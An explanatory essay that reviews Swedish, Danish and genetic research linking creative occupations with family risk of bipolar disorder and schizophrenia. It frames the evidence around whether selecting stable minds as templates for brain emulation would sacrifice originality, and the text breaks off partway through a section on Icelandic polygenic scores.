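# Creativity, schizotypy and bipolar risk: would selecting stable minds remove the sources of new ideas?

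## The question: what would be selected, and what might be lost

National registers in Sweden and Denmark show that people with a close relative who has bipolar disorder or schizophrenia are somewhat more likely than others to work in the arts and sciences. Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania or hypomania, and usually of depression. Mania is a state of extreme energy and elation that severely impairs judgement. Hypomania is a milder rise in mood, energy and speed of thought, without that severe impairment. Schizophrenia is a severe disorder that causes hallucinations, delusions and, often, withdrawal from other people.

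Psychiatrists have mostly studied the link between creativity and psychiatric risk to understand their patients, or to explain why such damaging disorders persist. The link would also matter to anyone who one day had to choose a few human minds and copy each of them many times. That person would have good reasons to prefer stable minds, since a weakness in one original might appear in every copy. But if the dispositions behind psychiatric risk are also among the sources of new ideas, choosing stable minds could produce copies that are reliable but lack originality. Developers who make an AI system predictable and then run it for millions of users face a related question, though the relevant evidence is different.

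### Emulations and templates

Brain emulation, a hypothetical technology, would force this choice on people. An emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing the causes inside it. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Presumably an emulation would also form new ideas the way the diarist does, rather than rearranging what the diarist wrote, as the language model might.

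A template is the scanned person, or a saved state of the emulation, from which an operator makes working copies. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) writes that a new copy would begin with exactly the memories and mental habits of the emulation it was copied from, and that the two would become less alike as their experiences differed.

There would probably be few templates, at least at first. Current methods of mapping a brain in enough detail destroy it, so each candidate can be scanned only once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong whose author worked with an AI model, roughly estimates that scanning one human brain would cost about $4 billion with an improved version of today's microscopes. That cost could fall a long way, but Hanson, who assumes that emulations have become cheap to run, still expects most wages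 to go to copies of about a thousand people. He lists "non-neurotic" among the traits they would tend to share.

Human emulation is still far off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, measures about one cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a complete human emulation is a few decades away.

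### Four things that people call stability

"Stable" sounds like one property. People use the word for at least four.

"Stable" can mean free of mental illness, like a woman of fifty who has never had a psychiatric disorder. It can also mean even in mood, like a man who feels much the same in the week of his promotion as in the week his car breaks down. Employers who want stable workers often mean people with steady output, such as a translator who delivers ten clean pages every working day. Anyone who worries about giving copied minds power will care about unchanging goals, like those of a campaigner who wants roughly the same things for the world at seventy as she did at thirty.

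A person can easily be stable in one sense and not in another. A placid novelist with no diagnosis may write nothing for two years and then finish a book in six weeks. Someone with bipolar disorder may go a decade without an episode, with an even mood and regular work, and still have the disorder. Healthy people change religion, party and career. Flat emotion is one of the traits that resemble a mild form of schizophrenia, so an operator who screened only for even mood might let people with that trait through, or even favour them.

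Some evidence suggests that psychiatric traits do not line up along one scale either. Zabelina, Condon and Beeman (2014), in *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, gave a hundred young adults six questionnaires, covering schizotypal, psychotic-like, hypomanic and autistic traits, attention problems and depression, and looked for a common factor, the statistical sign of a single dimension beneath all the answers. One factor accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in the average question, and no solution with up to ten factors fitted the data well. A hundred people are too few for this kind of analysis, and the researchers call the result preliminary, but it gives no support to the idea of one quantity called instability that an operator could measure and cut off at some level.

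### Being ill, carrying risk, having a trait, being in a state

Arguments about creativity and "madness" often confuse four different things, two of which are illness and liability. Illness is the disorder. Liability is a person's inherited and acquired risk of a disorder, whether or not it ever appears. If one identical twin has schizophrenia and the other is well, both have essentially the same inherited liability. Researchers can't observe liability directly, so they infer it from illness among a person's relatives or estimate part of it with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.

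A trait is a lasting feature of a person, and healthy people have traits that resemble mild psychiatric symptoms. Schizotypy is a set of these traits that resembles schizophrenia. Positive schizotypy consists of unusual experiences and beliefs, while negative schizotypy consists of flat emotion and withdrawal. Some healthy people also have a hypomanic temperament, a lasting tendency towards high spirits, restlessness and racing thoughts. States, such as hypomania or an ordinary bad week, are temporary.

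All four conditions turned up among the hundred young adults whom Zabelina and colleagues tested:

- Illness was rare. None of the participants had been in hospital for psychiatric reasons, though one was taking medication for a current depression.
- Seven had a parent or sibling with a diagnosed psychiatric illness, and in two cases the relative had bipolar disorder. Those two probably carried a raised liability to it, with no sign of the disorder themselves.
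- Traits varied a great deal. On a schizotypy questionnaire of 22 yes-or-no items, such as "I am an odd, unusual person", scores ran from 0 to 19 with an average of about 8. On a hypomanic scale of 48 items they ran from 3 to 36.
- For depression the researchers used an inventory of how a person feels at the moment, which is closer to a state. Scores ran from 0 to 30, and some of the high scorers may have felt fine a month later.

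Who remains as a possible template depends on how the operator screens candidates. Rejecting only people who are ill would keep their healthy siblings, the group the register findings mostly concern. Rejecting anyone with a family history or a high polygenic score would remove many of those siblings too. A questionnaire would identify people with the trait whatever their family history, provided they answered honestly, which candidates for a coveted role might not.

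Temporary mental states raise a problem specific to emulation, because every copy starts in the state the template was in when the operator saved it. A mood that would have passed in the person becomes the starting point of each copy. A stable person also doesn't guarantee a stable emulation. The LessWrong memo argues that small errors in the rules for how a model's synapses change over hours and days would probably have something like the effect of long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality rather than an incoherent one. That is an inference from how sensitive real brains are to drugs, hormones and lost sleep, since there are no human emulations to check it against.

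### What counts as creative, and how researchers measure it

Most researchers define creative work as both original and effective. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that this definition is widely accepted, though it has proved hard to turn into a score. It excludes a page of random words, which is original but useless, and a correct tax return, which is useful but contains nothing new. Usefulness also depends on who is judging. *Creative thinking and cognitive estimation in Parkinson’s disease* (2024) quotes a 1974 definition by Stein, in which a significant group must accept the work as useful, tenable or satisfying "at some point in time". An operator who picks templates today can rely only on current judgments of what is useful.

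Studies of creativity and mental illness use three stand-ins for the real thing, and each leaves something out.

One way to measure creativity is by occupation. Researchers use national registers to count people in creative occupations, meaning jobs in the arts or sciences, though the list of jobs varies between studies. This gives them very large samples and data that don't depend on people's opinions of their own talent. But it counts unimaginative wedding photographers as creative, and it misses inventive plumbers and anything people create outside work. People also take jobs for reasons other than talent. If the arts tolerate odd hours and behaviour better than banking does, people with some psychiatric risk may end up there without having more ideas.

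Laboratory tests measure creative thinking more directly. They usually test divergent thinking, the production of many different answers to an open question. A participant might get two or three minutes to list uses for a brick, and the researchers then score the number of answers and their originality. *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale* describes such tests as capturing only one aspect of creative potential. They barely measure whether anyone would want an idea or whether the person who had it would spend years making it work. Sources differ in how they describe the tests' ability to predict real accomplishment. *Being Creative Makes You Happier* (2021) cites a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, in support of calling them a good predictor, while Zabelina and colleagues describe the usual correlation as modest.

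The remaining measure is recorded achievement. Participants fill in a form such as the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which covers ten artistic and scientific fields, and researchers add up the points. Of the three measures, this comes closest to measuring output that is both new and useful, but scores also depend on persistence, money, education and luck. They reveal little about the creativity of young people, who have not had time to achieve much. That matters if, as Hanson expects, operators come to prefer young templates after the first scans because young people learn better.

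Whether a trait is linked to creativity can depend on how creativity is measured. In their second study, after adjusting for academic test scores, Zabelina and colleagues found that hypomanic traits and psychoticism (roughly, odd beliefs and experiences) were associated with higher recorded achievement, and with higher divergent-thinking scores when independent judges rated how creative the answers were. When the researchers scored the tests by the standard manual instead, none of the psychiatric trait scales reliably predicted the scores.

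### The argument, step by step

The worry about selecting stable minds depends on six claims.

1. Creative people and their relatives carry more liability to bipolar disorder and schizophrenia than other people do.
2. Shared genes explain part of this overlap.
3. The genes act through cognitive styles, such as loose association between ideas or the quick thinking that comes with raised mood.
4. Those styles produce ideas that are new and useful.
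5. Screening for stability removes the people who have the styles.
6. Copying offers no way round the loss.

The conclusion depends on all six claims. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have about a 26 per cent chance, since 0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26. The size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists, and effects also shrink when multiplied together. Genes might explain a real but tiny part of the overlap, and the styles might produce a few more ideas or most of the good ones.

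Researchers have been able to test the claims about liability, genes, styles and ideas because they concern living people. But the evidence for each claim could have another explanation. Families pass on books, money and habits along with genes. A style of thinking may accompany creative work without causing it, or may help only people who are also clever and disciplined enough to throw out bad ideas.

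Whether a screen would remove the thinking styles linked to creativity depends partly on how many creative people have high risk. Their average risk could be raised even if most of them have ordinary risk, and a screen would then leave most of them in place. The answer also depends on which kind of stability the operator wants. Nearly all the research concerns illness and mood, and a link between bipolar liability and painting is very weak evidence about people whose goals stay fixed.

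Nobody has tested the claim about copying, and nobody can yet. The reasoning is that a thousand copies of one person bring the same habits of thought to a problem, however far their experiences later diverge, and that a fixed set of templates has no births to bring in new kinds of mind. Hanson also assumes that nobody will be able to usefully rearrange an emulated brain beyond a limited set of tweaks, which would make it hard to add originality later. However, an operator could keep a few less stable templates alongside the steady ones, or save the same template in more than one mood and run the livelier version only when the work needs it. If those options are cheap and safe, the loss is avoidable even if the rest of the argument is true.

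## Creative jobs among patients and their relatives: the Swedish and Danish registers

The case against selecting for stability starts from the claim that people who do creative work, and their relatives, carry more liability to bipolar disorder and schizophrenia than others do. For a long time the evidence came from biographies of famous people and studies of small groups of writers. The psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen, for example, compared 30 writers at the Iowa Writers' Workshop with healthy controls and found more mood disorders among the writers, especially bipolar disorder. But a researcher choosing which famous people to study can easily favor the troubled ones, and 30 writers from one workshop are a small sample. Sweden and Denmark offer better evidence because both keep records of hospital treatment, jobs and family ties for nearly everyone who lives there.

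### How a register study works

Every resident of Sweden has a personal identity number, which appears in the hospital records, the census and the register of families. If a woman was first admitted to hospital with mania in 1982, her number links that admission to the jobs she reported in each census. The family register links her to her parents, siblings, children and cousins, and their numbers link to their jobs. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, joins the records and removes the identities.

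For comparison, the researchers then randomly draw ten people from the population for the woman and ten for each of her relatives, matched on sex and birth year. These controls must have been alive and living in Sweden on the date of her first admission, with no hospital stay for the disorder up to then. Men and women, and people born in 1910 and 1950, had very different chances of becoming a professor or a composer, so an unmatched comparison would mix those differences up with the effect of illness in the family.

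The last step is to compare how many people in each group held a creative job, which the researchers express as an odds ratio. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 controls hold such a job, roughly the share in the Danish population, and 20 of every 1,000 siblings of patients do. The controls' odds are 15 to 985 and the siblings' odds are 20 to 980. Dividing the siblings' odds by the controls' gives 1.34, almost exactly what Swedish researchers first found for siblings of people with bipolar disorder. "A third more likely" therefore means about five extra people in a thousand, and 980 of the 1,000 siblings still do other work. Each odds ratio also has a margin of error, the 95 per cent confidence interval. If that interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

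Researchers study relatives because illness interferes with work. Psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that is typical of schizophrenia, most often begins in people's twenties, when they would otherwise be finishing a degree or starting a career. A low rate of creative jobs among patients could therefore hide a lot of talent. A high rate would also be hard to interpret, since jobs in the arts may allow more irregular hours than other work. Neither problem applies to siblings who never fell ill. On average they share half of the patient's genetic variation, and they usually grew up in the same home.

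### Sweden: the families of 300,000 patients

In *Creativity and mental disorder*, Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2011) applied this method to everyone treated as an inpatient in Swedish hospitals between 1973 and 2003 for schizophrenia (54,042 people), bipolar disorder (29,644) or unipolar depression, meaning depression without mania (217,771). They counted people with several diagnoses only once, giving schizophrenia precedence over bipolar disorder and bipolar disorder precedence over depression.

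Their list of creative occupations was divided into scientific (university teachers) and artistic (visual artists, photographers, designers, display artists, performers, composers, musicians, authors and other literary workers). Anyone who reported one of these jobs in the 1960, 1970, 1980 or 1990 census counted as creative. The table gives the odds ratios for patients and for each degree of relative.

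| Relation to the patient | Schizophrenia | Bipolar disorder | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients themselves | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| Parents | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.09 |
| Siblings | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Children | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Aunts and uncles | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Half-siblings | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Nieces and nephews | 1.06 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Cousins | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.92 |

The researchers left out of the table any relative who had ever been an inpatient for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression, so the extra creative jobs belong to people who were never hospitalized for these disorders. Some of them may still have been ill. The hospital register didn't include people treated only as outpatients, and a brother with untreated hypomania, or with depression treated by his family doctor, would also have been counted.

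Parents and siblings of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder were clearly more likely to hold creative jobs than their controls. People with bipolar disorder held creative jobs about as often as their own siblings. People with schizophrenia held them about as often as their controls overall, but were much less likely to teach at a university (0.63) and more likely to work in the visual arts (1.30). People with depression and their relatives showed no consistent pattern, which suggests that creative work is not associated with mental illness in general.

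### Genes, homes or clever families?

The researchers thought genes were the more likely explanation, partly because the excess shrinks as kinship becomes more distant. Siblings, parents and children share half of a patient's genetic variation on average, aunts, nephews and half-siblings a quarter, and cousins an eighth. The table fits this only roughly, since aunts and uncles of people with schizophrenia have a higher odds ratio than the patients' children, who are genetically closer. Growing up with a severely ill parent may have kept some of those children from getting an education, which would hide any inherited advantage. More distant relatives also share less of their upbringing, since cousins usually grow up in different homes, so this pattern can't separate genes from family culture.

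Half-siblings allow a more direct test. Children who share only a mother are as closely related as children who share only a father, but they are much more likely to live together, because about nine in ten Swedish children stayed with their mother after a divorce. If the home mattered most, a patient's maternal half-siblings should hold more creative jobs than the paternal ones. Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues found no significant difference and took this as support for genes, while acknowledging that the comparison had low statistical power. The odds ratios were in fact slightly higher for maternal half-siblings, at 1.26 against 1.08 in families with schizophrenia and 1.21 against 1.03 in families with bipolar disorder. But the confidence intervals are so wide (0.75 to 1.94 for the maternal half-siblings of bipolar patients) that the results are compatible with either explanation.

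Intelligence does not seem to explain the pattern. The Swedish army tested nearly all men at 18 or 19 and scored them from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. Men in creative occupations averaged 6.4, men with schizophrenia 4.1 and men with bipolar disorder 4.8. Since low scores go with illness and high scores with creative jobs, differences in intelligence should weaken the link between the two. Adjusting for test scores raised the odds ratio for brothers of people with schizophrenia from 1.41 to 1.50 and hardly changed the one for brothers of people with bipolar disorder. The adjustment covers only men because the army didn't test women.

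The comparison group was accountants and auditors, whose work was assumed to be conventional. Male accountants scored 6.4 on the army test, the same as men in creative jobs, which makes them a good comparison in that respect. Patients and their close relatives were no more likely than controls to become accountants, and in families with schizophrenia or depression they were generally less likely to. If intelligence or education alone explained why these families had more people in creative jobs, they should have had more accountants too.

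Missing data is a bigger problem. The researchers had to drop everyone without a recorded occupation, which excluded 55 per cent of the people with schizophrenia and 20 per cent of their controls. For bipolar disorder the gap was smaller, 25 per cent against 18. The schizophrenia findings therefore describe only the minority who were well enough to report a job. To check the direction of any bias, the researchers looked at the patients' siblings. When the patient had no recorded job, 2.57 per cent of the siblings had creative occupations, compared with 1.95 per cent when the patient had one. The missing patients seem to come from slightly more creative families, so the odds ratio of 0.98 may be too low. The gap in missing data was small for siblings (18 against 15 per cent), which is another reason to put more weight on the relatives than on the patients.

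### A larger Swedish sample, and the special case of authors

The same group soon repeated the study on a much larger scale. In *Mental illness, suicide and creativity*, Kyaga, Landén and colleagues (2013) studied 1,173,763 patients, extended the hospital records to 2009, included some outpatients from 2001 on, and added two more censuses and a job register for the 2000s. They also looked at anxiety disorders, alcohol and drug abuse, autism, ADHD, anorexia and suicide.

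The findings for relatives held up, though the associations were somewhat smaller. Siblings had an odds ratio of 1.26 in families with schizophrenia and 1.20 in families with bipolar disorder, and parents had 1.51 and 1.33. The findings for patients mostly did not hold up. People with schizophrenia were now clearly less likely than their controls to hold a creative job (odds ratio 0.75). The odds ratio for people with bipolar disorder fell from 1.35 to 1.08, and this small remaining advantage came entirely from the arts, since they were slightly less likely than controls to teach at a university. The results for relatives are a little harder to interpret because this time the researchers excluded only relatives who had the same disorder as the patient. The sister of a man with schizophrenia, for example, could have bipolar disorder and still be counted.

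Most other diagnoses were associated with fewer creative jobs. The odds ratio for alcohol abuse was 0.70 among patients and 0.75 among their siblings, and for drug abuse it was lower still among patients. But siblings of people with autism or anorexia held more creative jobs than controls did. Autism involves neither mania nor psychosis, so if that result is right, the usual explanation of mild madness and loosened thinking doesn't fully explain the family link. The researchers suggested that the intense, narrow interests typical of autism might help people in demanding fields.

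Authors were an exception to nearly all of these findings. They were about twice as likely as controls to have a diagnosis of schizophrenia (2.09) or bipolar disorder (2.21), and more likely to have depression, an anxiety disorder or an addiction. They were also about one and a half times as likely to die by suicide. The Swedish word in the census, *författare*, implies someone known for writing, especially literary writing, so the group is narrower than everyone who writes for a living. Many of the older studies of troubled genius were studies of writers. If writers are unusual even among creative people, those studies would have greatly overstated the general link.

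Kyaga and colleagues also raised the possibility of social drift, in which people whose illness makes an ordinary job difficult end up self-employed in the arts. They thought this could explain some of the artistic jobs among patients, but not the university posts, which require getting through a series of exams and appointments. Drift is a much weaker explanation for creative jobs among relatives who were never ill.

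### Starting from the artists and the academics

Both studies start with patients and then look at jobs. Starting with creative people and then looking for illness avoids some of the trouble with missing careers.

In *Artistic creativity and risk for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unipolar depression*, MacCabe, Sariaslan and colleagues (2018) studied education among 4,454,763 people aged 20 to 64 who were born in Sweden. They identified those who had completed a course in an artistic subject at university or upper secondary school, and counted how many had been in hospital with one of the three disorders. Most people finish their studies several years before a first admission, and the average age at first admission in this sample was between 32 and 36. Illness is thus less likely to have caused the choice of subject, though early, undiagnosed symptoms might have influenced it.

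People with an artistic education had odds ratios of 1.90 for schizophrenia, 1.62 for bipolar disorder and 1.39 for depression. About 6 in every 1,000 people in the sample had been in hospital with bipolar disorder, so an odds ratio of 1.62 means about 10 in every 1,000 former arts students. The links were stronger for core arts such as painting, music and theatre than for a broad list of arts and media courses, and stronger for visual than for performing arts. Adjusting for army test scores made almost no difference. As a check, the researchers also tested two links they did not expect to find. Diabetes was no more common among arts students, and law students had no raised risk of any of the three disorders.

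They then compared 147,477 pairs of siblings in which only one had an artistic education. If factors that siblings share, such as wealth, a bohemian household or the general level of family risk, explained the whole link, the artistic sibling would be no more likely to fall ill than the other. The links were somewhat weaker within pairs but didn't disappear. What remains could come from genes the siblings don't share, the temperament of the one who chose art school, or the precarious life that often follows it. This study linked depression with artistic education, whereas the 2011 Swedish study found no link between depression and creative occupations.

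In Denmark, *Schizophrenia and Bipolar Illness in the Relatives of University Scientists* (Parnas, Sandsten and colleagues, 2019) compared 11,803 people in tenured posts at three universities with six controls each, matched for age, sex and municipality. The academics were less likely than controls to have any mental disorder (odds ratio 0.44), bipolar disorder (0.43) or schizophrenia (0.17). But schizophrenia was more common among their siblings, children, nieces and nephews than among the relatives of controls, and bipolar disorder was more common among their parents, grandparents, nieces and nephews. Academic careers seem to exclude many people with severe disorders while keeping people from families where such disorders are more common.

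This result calls for caution. The researchers adjusted for the relatives' own education, as a stand-in for intelligence, but schizophrenia often cuts an education short. Among people who left school early, a professor's brother is more likely than most to have left because he was ill, since his family background would otherwise have kept him studying. Comparing him with other early leavers can therefore make illness look more common in academic families than it is. Maternal half-siblings of academics also had a raised risk of schizophrenia while paternal half-siblings did not, which again suggests that the link is not purely genetic.

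### Denmark: fewer patients in creative jobs

The Swedish evidence that patients are themselves unusually creative looks weakest beside a newer Danish study. In *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations*, Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2024) used records for 2,524,325 people born between 1946 and 1975, of whom 18,729 were diagnosed with bipolar disorder or mania between 1995 and 2015. For each year, the researchers compared the jobs of people with some earnings, adjusting for sex, year of birth and calendar year.

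About 11.8 per 1,000 people with bipolar disorder held a creative job, 20 per cent fewer than the 14.7 per 1,000 in the population. They were 39 per cent less likely than the population to be academics, 23 per cent less likely to be architects and 15 per cent less likely to be writers. They worked more often as clerks, librarians, waiters and bartenders, and were about 80 per cent less likely to be certain kinds of manager.

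Musicians were the exception. People with bipolar disorder were 50 per cent more likely than the general population to be musicians or composers, but the rates were low, at about 0.9 per 1,000 compared with 0.6. Among the 18,729 patients, this means at most about 17 musicians in a typical year, where one would expect 11. The researchers tested eight occupations separately, so one modest positive result could be luck. Other evidence on musicians is mixed. The review *Mental health and music engagement* describes a large Swedish twin sample in which people who played an instrument reported more schizotypal symptoms than people who didn't, but had no more diagnoses of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. It also cites American health records in which musicians had an odds ratio of 1.18 for bipolar disorder.

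Healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder were again more likely than the general population to hold a creative job, but the excess was smaller than in Sweden, at 11 per cent (about 16.3 people per 1,000 instead of 14.7). It was 35 per cent among visual artists and 28 per cent among architects. The estimates for musicians (23 per cent) and writers (16 per cent) were less certain, and academics had no excess. The uncertainty range for the overall Danish figure is about 2 to 19 per cent. The corresponding range in the larger Swedish study is 14 to 27 per cent, so the true effect could easily be the same in both countries, somewhere in the high teens.

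### Does family money explain it?

Family wealth is an obvious alternative explanation for the link between psychiatric diagnoses and creative jobs. In the 1990 Swedish census, visual arts jobs paid an average of 118,000 kronor a year, compared with 199,000 for accountants, and people with rich parents can more easily choose the lower-paid work. Rich parents may also be better at getting a child seen by a psychiatrist, so wealthy families could have both more diagnoses and more painters even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

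Biasi and colleagues found that 2.9 per cent of Danes whose parents were in the top tenth for wealth held creative jobs, against 0.4 per cent of those with parents in the bottom tenth. This sevenfold difference is far larger than any odds ratio for psychiatric risk in this literature. Parental wealth therefore predicts whether a Dane will work in the arts or at a university better than a relative's psychiatric illness does.

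But the researchers estimated that wealth explained at most 8 per cent of the link with bipolar disorder. Even that seems too high for the siblings, because their estimated excess rose slightly, from 1.56 to 1.70 per 1,000, after adjustment for whether their parents' wealth was above or below the median. If wealth had produced the excess, this adjustment should have reduced it. Finer divisions of wealth gave similar results.

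Parents' wealth did seem to affect how far siblings could follow a creative inclination. Among siblings of people with bipolar disorder, 3.0 per cent of those with the richest parents had creative jobs, compared with 0.4 per cent of those with the poorest. Biasi and colleagues interpret this as money amplifying a biological tendency, but the figures for the whole population are 2.9 and 0.4 per cent, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is weak evidence for that. Records of wealth also leave out much of what a family passes on. A schoolteacher and a church organist may have few assets but a house full of books and instruments, and nobody has adjusted for that.

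### Why Sweden and Denmark disagree about patients

The first Swedish study found that people with bipolar disorder were 35 per cent more likely to be in creative work, while the Danish study found they were 20 per cent less likely. The results probably differ largely because the researchers made different choices about whom to count as patients, when to look at people's jobs and which jobs to count as creative.

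The 2011 Swedish study included only people who had been admitted to hospital, while the Danish one included everyone with a diagnosis in the psychiatric register, admitted or not. Milder cases probably find work more easily, which should have made Danish patients look more creative than Swedish ones, so severity alone can't explain the gap. But the Swedish figure also fell, from 1.35 to 1.08, when the second study added some outpatients and later years, and the number of people with bipolar disorder more than doubled. Psychiatrists may have begun to diagnose bipolar disorder in people they would once have treated for depression, and people with depression are no more likely than others to hold creative jobs. Neither country's researchers tested this explanation.

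The timing of the jobs probably matters more. In Sweden, a lecturer in the 1970 census who was first admitted to hospital in 1985 counted permanently as creative, even if she never worked again. The Danish researchers looked at each year from 1995 to 2015 separately, so a patient who taught at a university for two years and then worked as a clerk for eighteen would add two creative years and eighteen ordinary ones. Illness that interrupts a creative career therefore reduces the creative years counted in Denmark, but doesn't change how the Swedish data classify the person.

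The job lists also differ. Only Denmark's includes architects, a profession in which patients were scarce. Danish "writers" are also a much broader group than the Swedish *författare*, because from 2010 they include the international job codes for journalists and for people in marketing and public relations. This makes it less surprising that Swedish authors had twice the usual rate of bipolar disorder while Danish patients were less likely than other people to be writers.

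Separating universities from the arts also removes some of the disagreement. Nearly two thirds of the Danish shortfall comes from academic posts, and in the larger Swedish study patients were also less likely than controls to teach at a university. The real conflict is over the arts. Swedish patients held artistic jobs more often than their controls (1.21), while Danish patients, apart from musicians, held them about as often as other people or less often. The siblings are the safer guide to what a stability screen would remove.

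### Ministers, psychologists and other awkward comparisons

If family psychiatric risk were linked specifically to having new ideas, it should be higher among people in creative jobs than among people in other jobs. The earlier Swedish studies compared creative jobs only with accountancy. In *Is an elevated family-genetic risk for major psychiatric disorders specific to creative occupations?*, Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues (2022) compared 1,137,354 people in 59 occupations, all managerial or requiring advanced education. They scored each person's family risk for ten disorders from illness among relatives as distant as the fifth degree, and adjusted the scores for the family's tendency to stay in education. They didn't decide beforehand which jobs were creative.

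Artists and authors had raised family risk, as did fourteen other occupational groups. Ministers and deacons had the highest family risk of depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and autism. Psychologists, social workers, doctors and university teachers had raised family risk for nine of the ten disorders, compared with seven for authors and journalists and five for creative and performing artists. Company directors, lawyers and statisticians were among the groups with no significant increase.

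The detailed results also give little support to a special link between creative jobs and bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. The highest family risks among artists and authors were for depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, with more modest increases for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. When Kendler and colleagues divided the occupations more finely, ministers and psychologists had the highest family risk of bipolar disorder, and visual artists had the highest for schizophrenia, in line with the earlier Swedish findings on visual art. Leaving out people who had become ill before entering their occupation barely changed the scores for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, so drift into occupations after illness does not explain them.

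A good sermon or a good hour of therapy takes imagination too, but if ministers, social workers and doctors all count as creative, the word no longer distinguishes them from most other educated people. A simpler reading is that family risk goes with an interest in inner life, meaning and other people's troubles, and that art is one of several careers that suit this interest. If an operator screened that interest out of a set of templates, the loss would still be real, but it would differ from the loss of novel ideas in the original argument.

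### What a job title can't show

These studies used occupation as a measure of creativity and did not examine any creative work. In the 1990 Swedish census, the largest of the three groups of creative workers was visual artists, designers, photographers and display artists, about 40,000 people. Most of them presumably did competent work to a brief. The scientific group consists of university teachers, so it excludes engineers and company researchers. Parnas and colleagues acknowledged that their own measure was weak because modern academic careers often reward the quantity of publications, committee work and networking.

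The registers also misclassify some people who earn a living from creative work. MacCabe and colleagues point out that these people may be recorded as self-employed or unemployed, and that those who manage a career despite psychosis tend to have late or mild illness. A man with schizophrenia who makes remarkable drawings but has no job is listed in the census without an occupation, so the researchers had to leave him out.

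Occupations are also sometimes miscoded. When Swedish statisticians compared census answers with interviews, the detailed job codes, which the studies use to identify authors and photographers, matched only about 70 per cent of the time. If these errors are random, they pull odds ratios towards 1, so the true differences in job-holding may be larger than the published ones. Even with accurate codes, holding a creative job would be an imperfect measure of having new ideas.

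A few researchers have measured creativity itself in people at risk. *Creativity and transition to bipolar disorder* reports on 1,105 people aged 15 to 35 who were assessed and then followed for over two years. Those at high risk of bipolar disorder had higher scores for recorded creative achievement than those at low risk, but the groups did not differ on the Barron-Welsh Art Scale, which scores people's liking for different drawn figures. Only 25 participants developed bipolar disorder, far too few to tell whether the more creative ones were more likely to. The higher achievement is at least consistent with the registers in showing that people who have the risk but not the illness can be more creatively active, which is the point that matters most for templates.

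## Shared genes: what polygenic scores say about psychosis risk and creative work

The Swedish and Danish registers show that creative jobs and psychosis run in some of the same families, but families share homes as well as genes. Researchers can instead use DNA from a blood sample to estimate part of a person's liability to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, even if no relative has ever been ill. They can then check whether people with higher liability are more likely to paint, write or do research.

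### How a polygenic score works

Human DNA differs from person to person at millions of places, called variants, usually by a single chemical letter. Everyone inherits one copy of each stretch of DNA from each parent, so a person can carry a given letter twice, once or not at all. To find out which letters are associated with schizophrenia, researchers compare tens of thousands of patients with people who don't have the disorder, one variant at a time. A letter that is slightly more common among the patients gets a small positive weight, and one that is slightly rarer gets a negative weight.

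A polygenic score is a weighted count of genetic variants. Suppose only three variants mattered, with weights of 0.05, 0.03 and −0.02. Anna carries two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third, so she scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Ben carries none of the first, one of the second and two of the third, so he scores 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. Based on these variants alone, Anna has the higher inherited risk. Real scores add up thousands of variants or more, and researchers rescale the totals into standard deviations, so that the average person scores 0 and about one person in six scores above 1.

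Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers building a polygenic score often keep only one from each cluster to avoid counting the same signal repeatedly. They also choose how strong the evidence for a variant must be to include it. For schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, a very loose threshold works best, including variants whose apparent effect would arise by chance one time in ten or even one in five. These disorders involve so many tiny effects that thousands of doubtful variants together improve the prediction.

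Researchers then test the score on people whose DNA was not used to set the weights, because a score always fits its own training sample too well. For example, Varney, Jedlovszky and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of polygenic scores on the relationship between psychosis and cognition*, wanted to test a schizophrenia score on adults from the original study, so they obtained weights calculated without those adults' data.

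Researchers usually judge a polygenic score by the "variance explained". They first predict an outcome from age, sex and ancestry, then add the score and see how much the prediction improves. Suppose a score explains 0.25 per cent of the variance in a creativity test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.05. If a woman's polygenic score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess of her test result moves from 100 to 100.75, and the typical error of the guess shrinks from 15 points to 14.98. With 100,000 people in the study, researchers could be practically certain that this effect was real, but it would still be useless for choosing between two candidates.

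### A thousand Icelandic artists

In the best-known study, *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity*, Power, Steinberg and colleagues (2015) tested scores for the two disorders on 86,292 Icelanders, roughly a quarter of the country. They first checked that the scores predicted the disorders themselves. The sample included 583 people with schizophrenia and 500 with bipolar disorder, and the scores explained at most 5.5 per cent of the variance in schizophrenia and 1.2 per cent in bipolar disorder. The bipolar score was weaker mainly because far fewer people with bipolar disorder had taken part in genetic studies by then.

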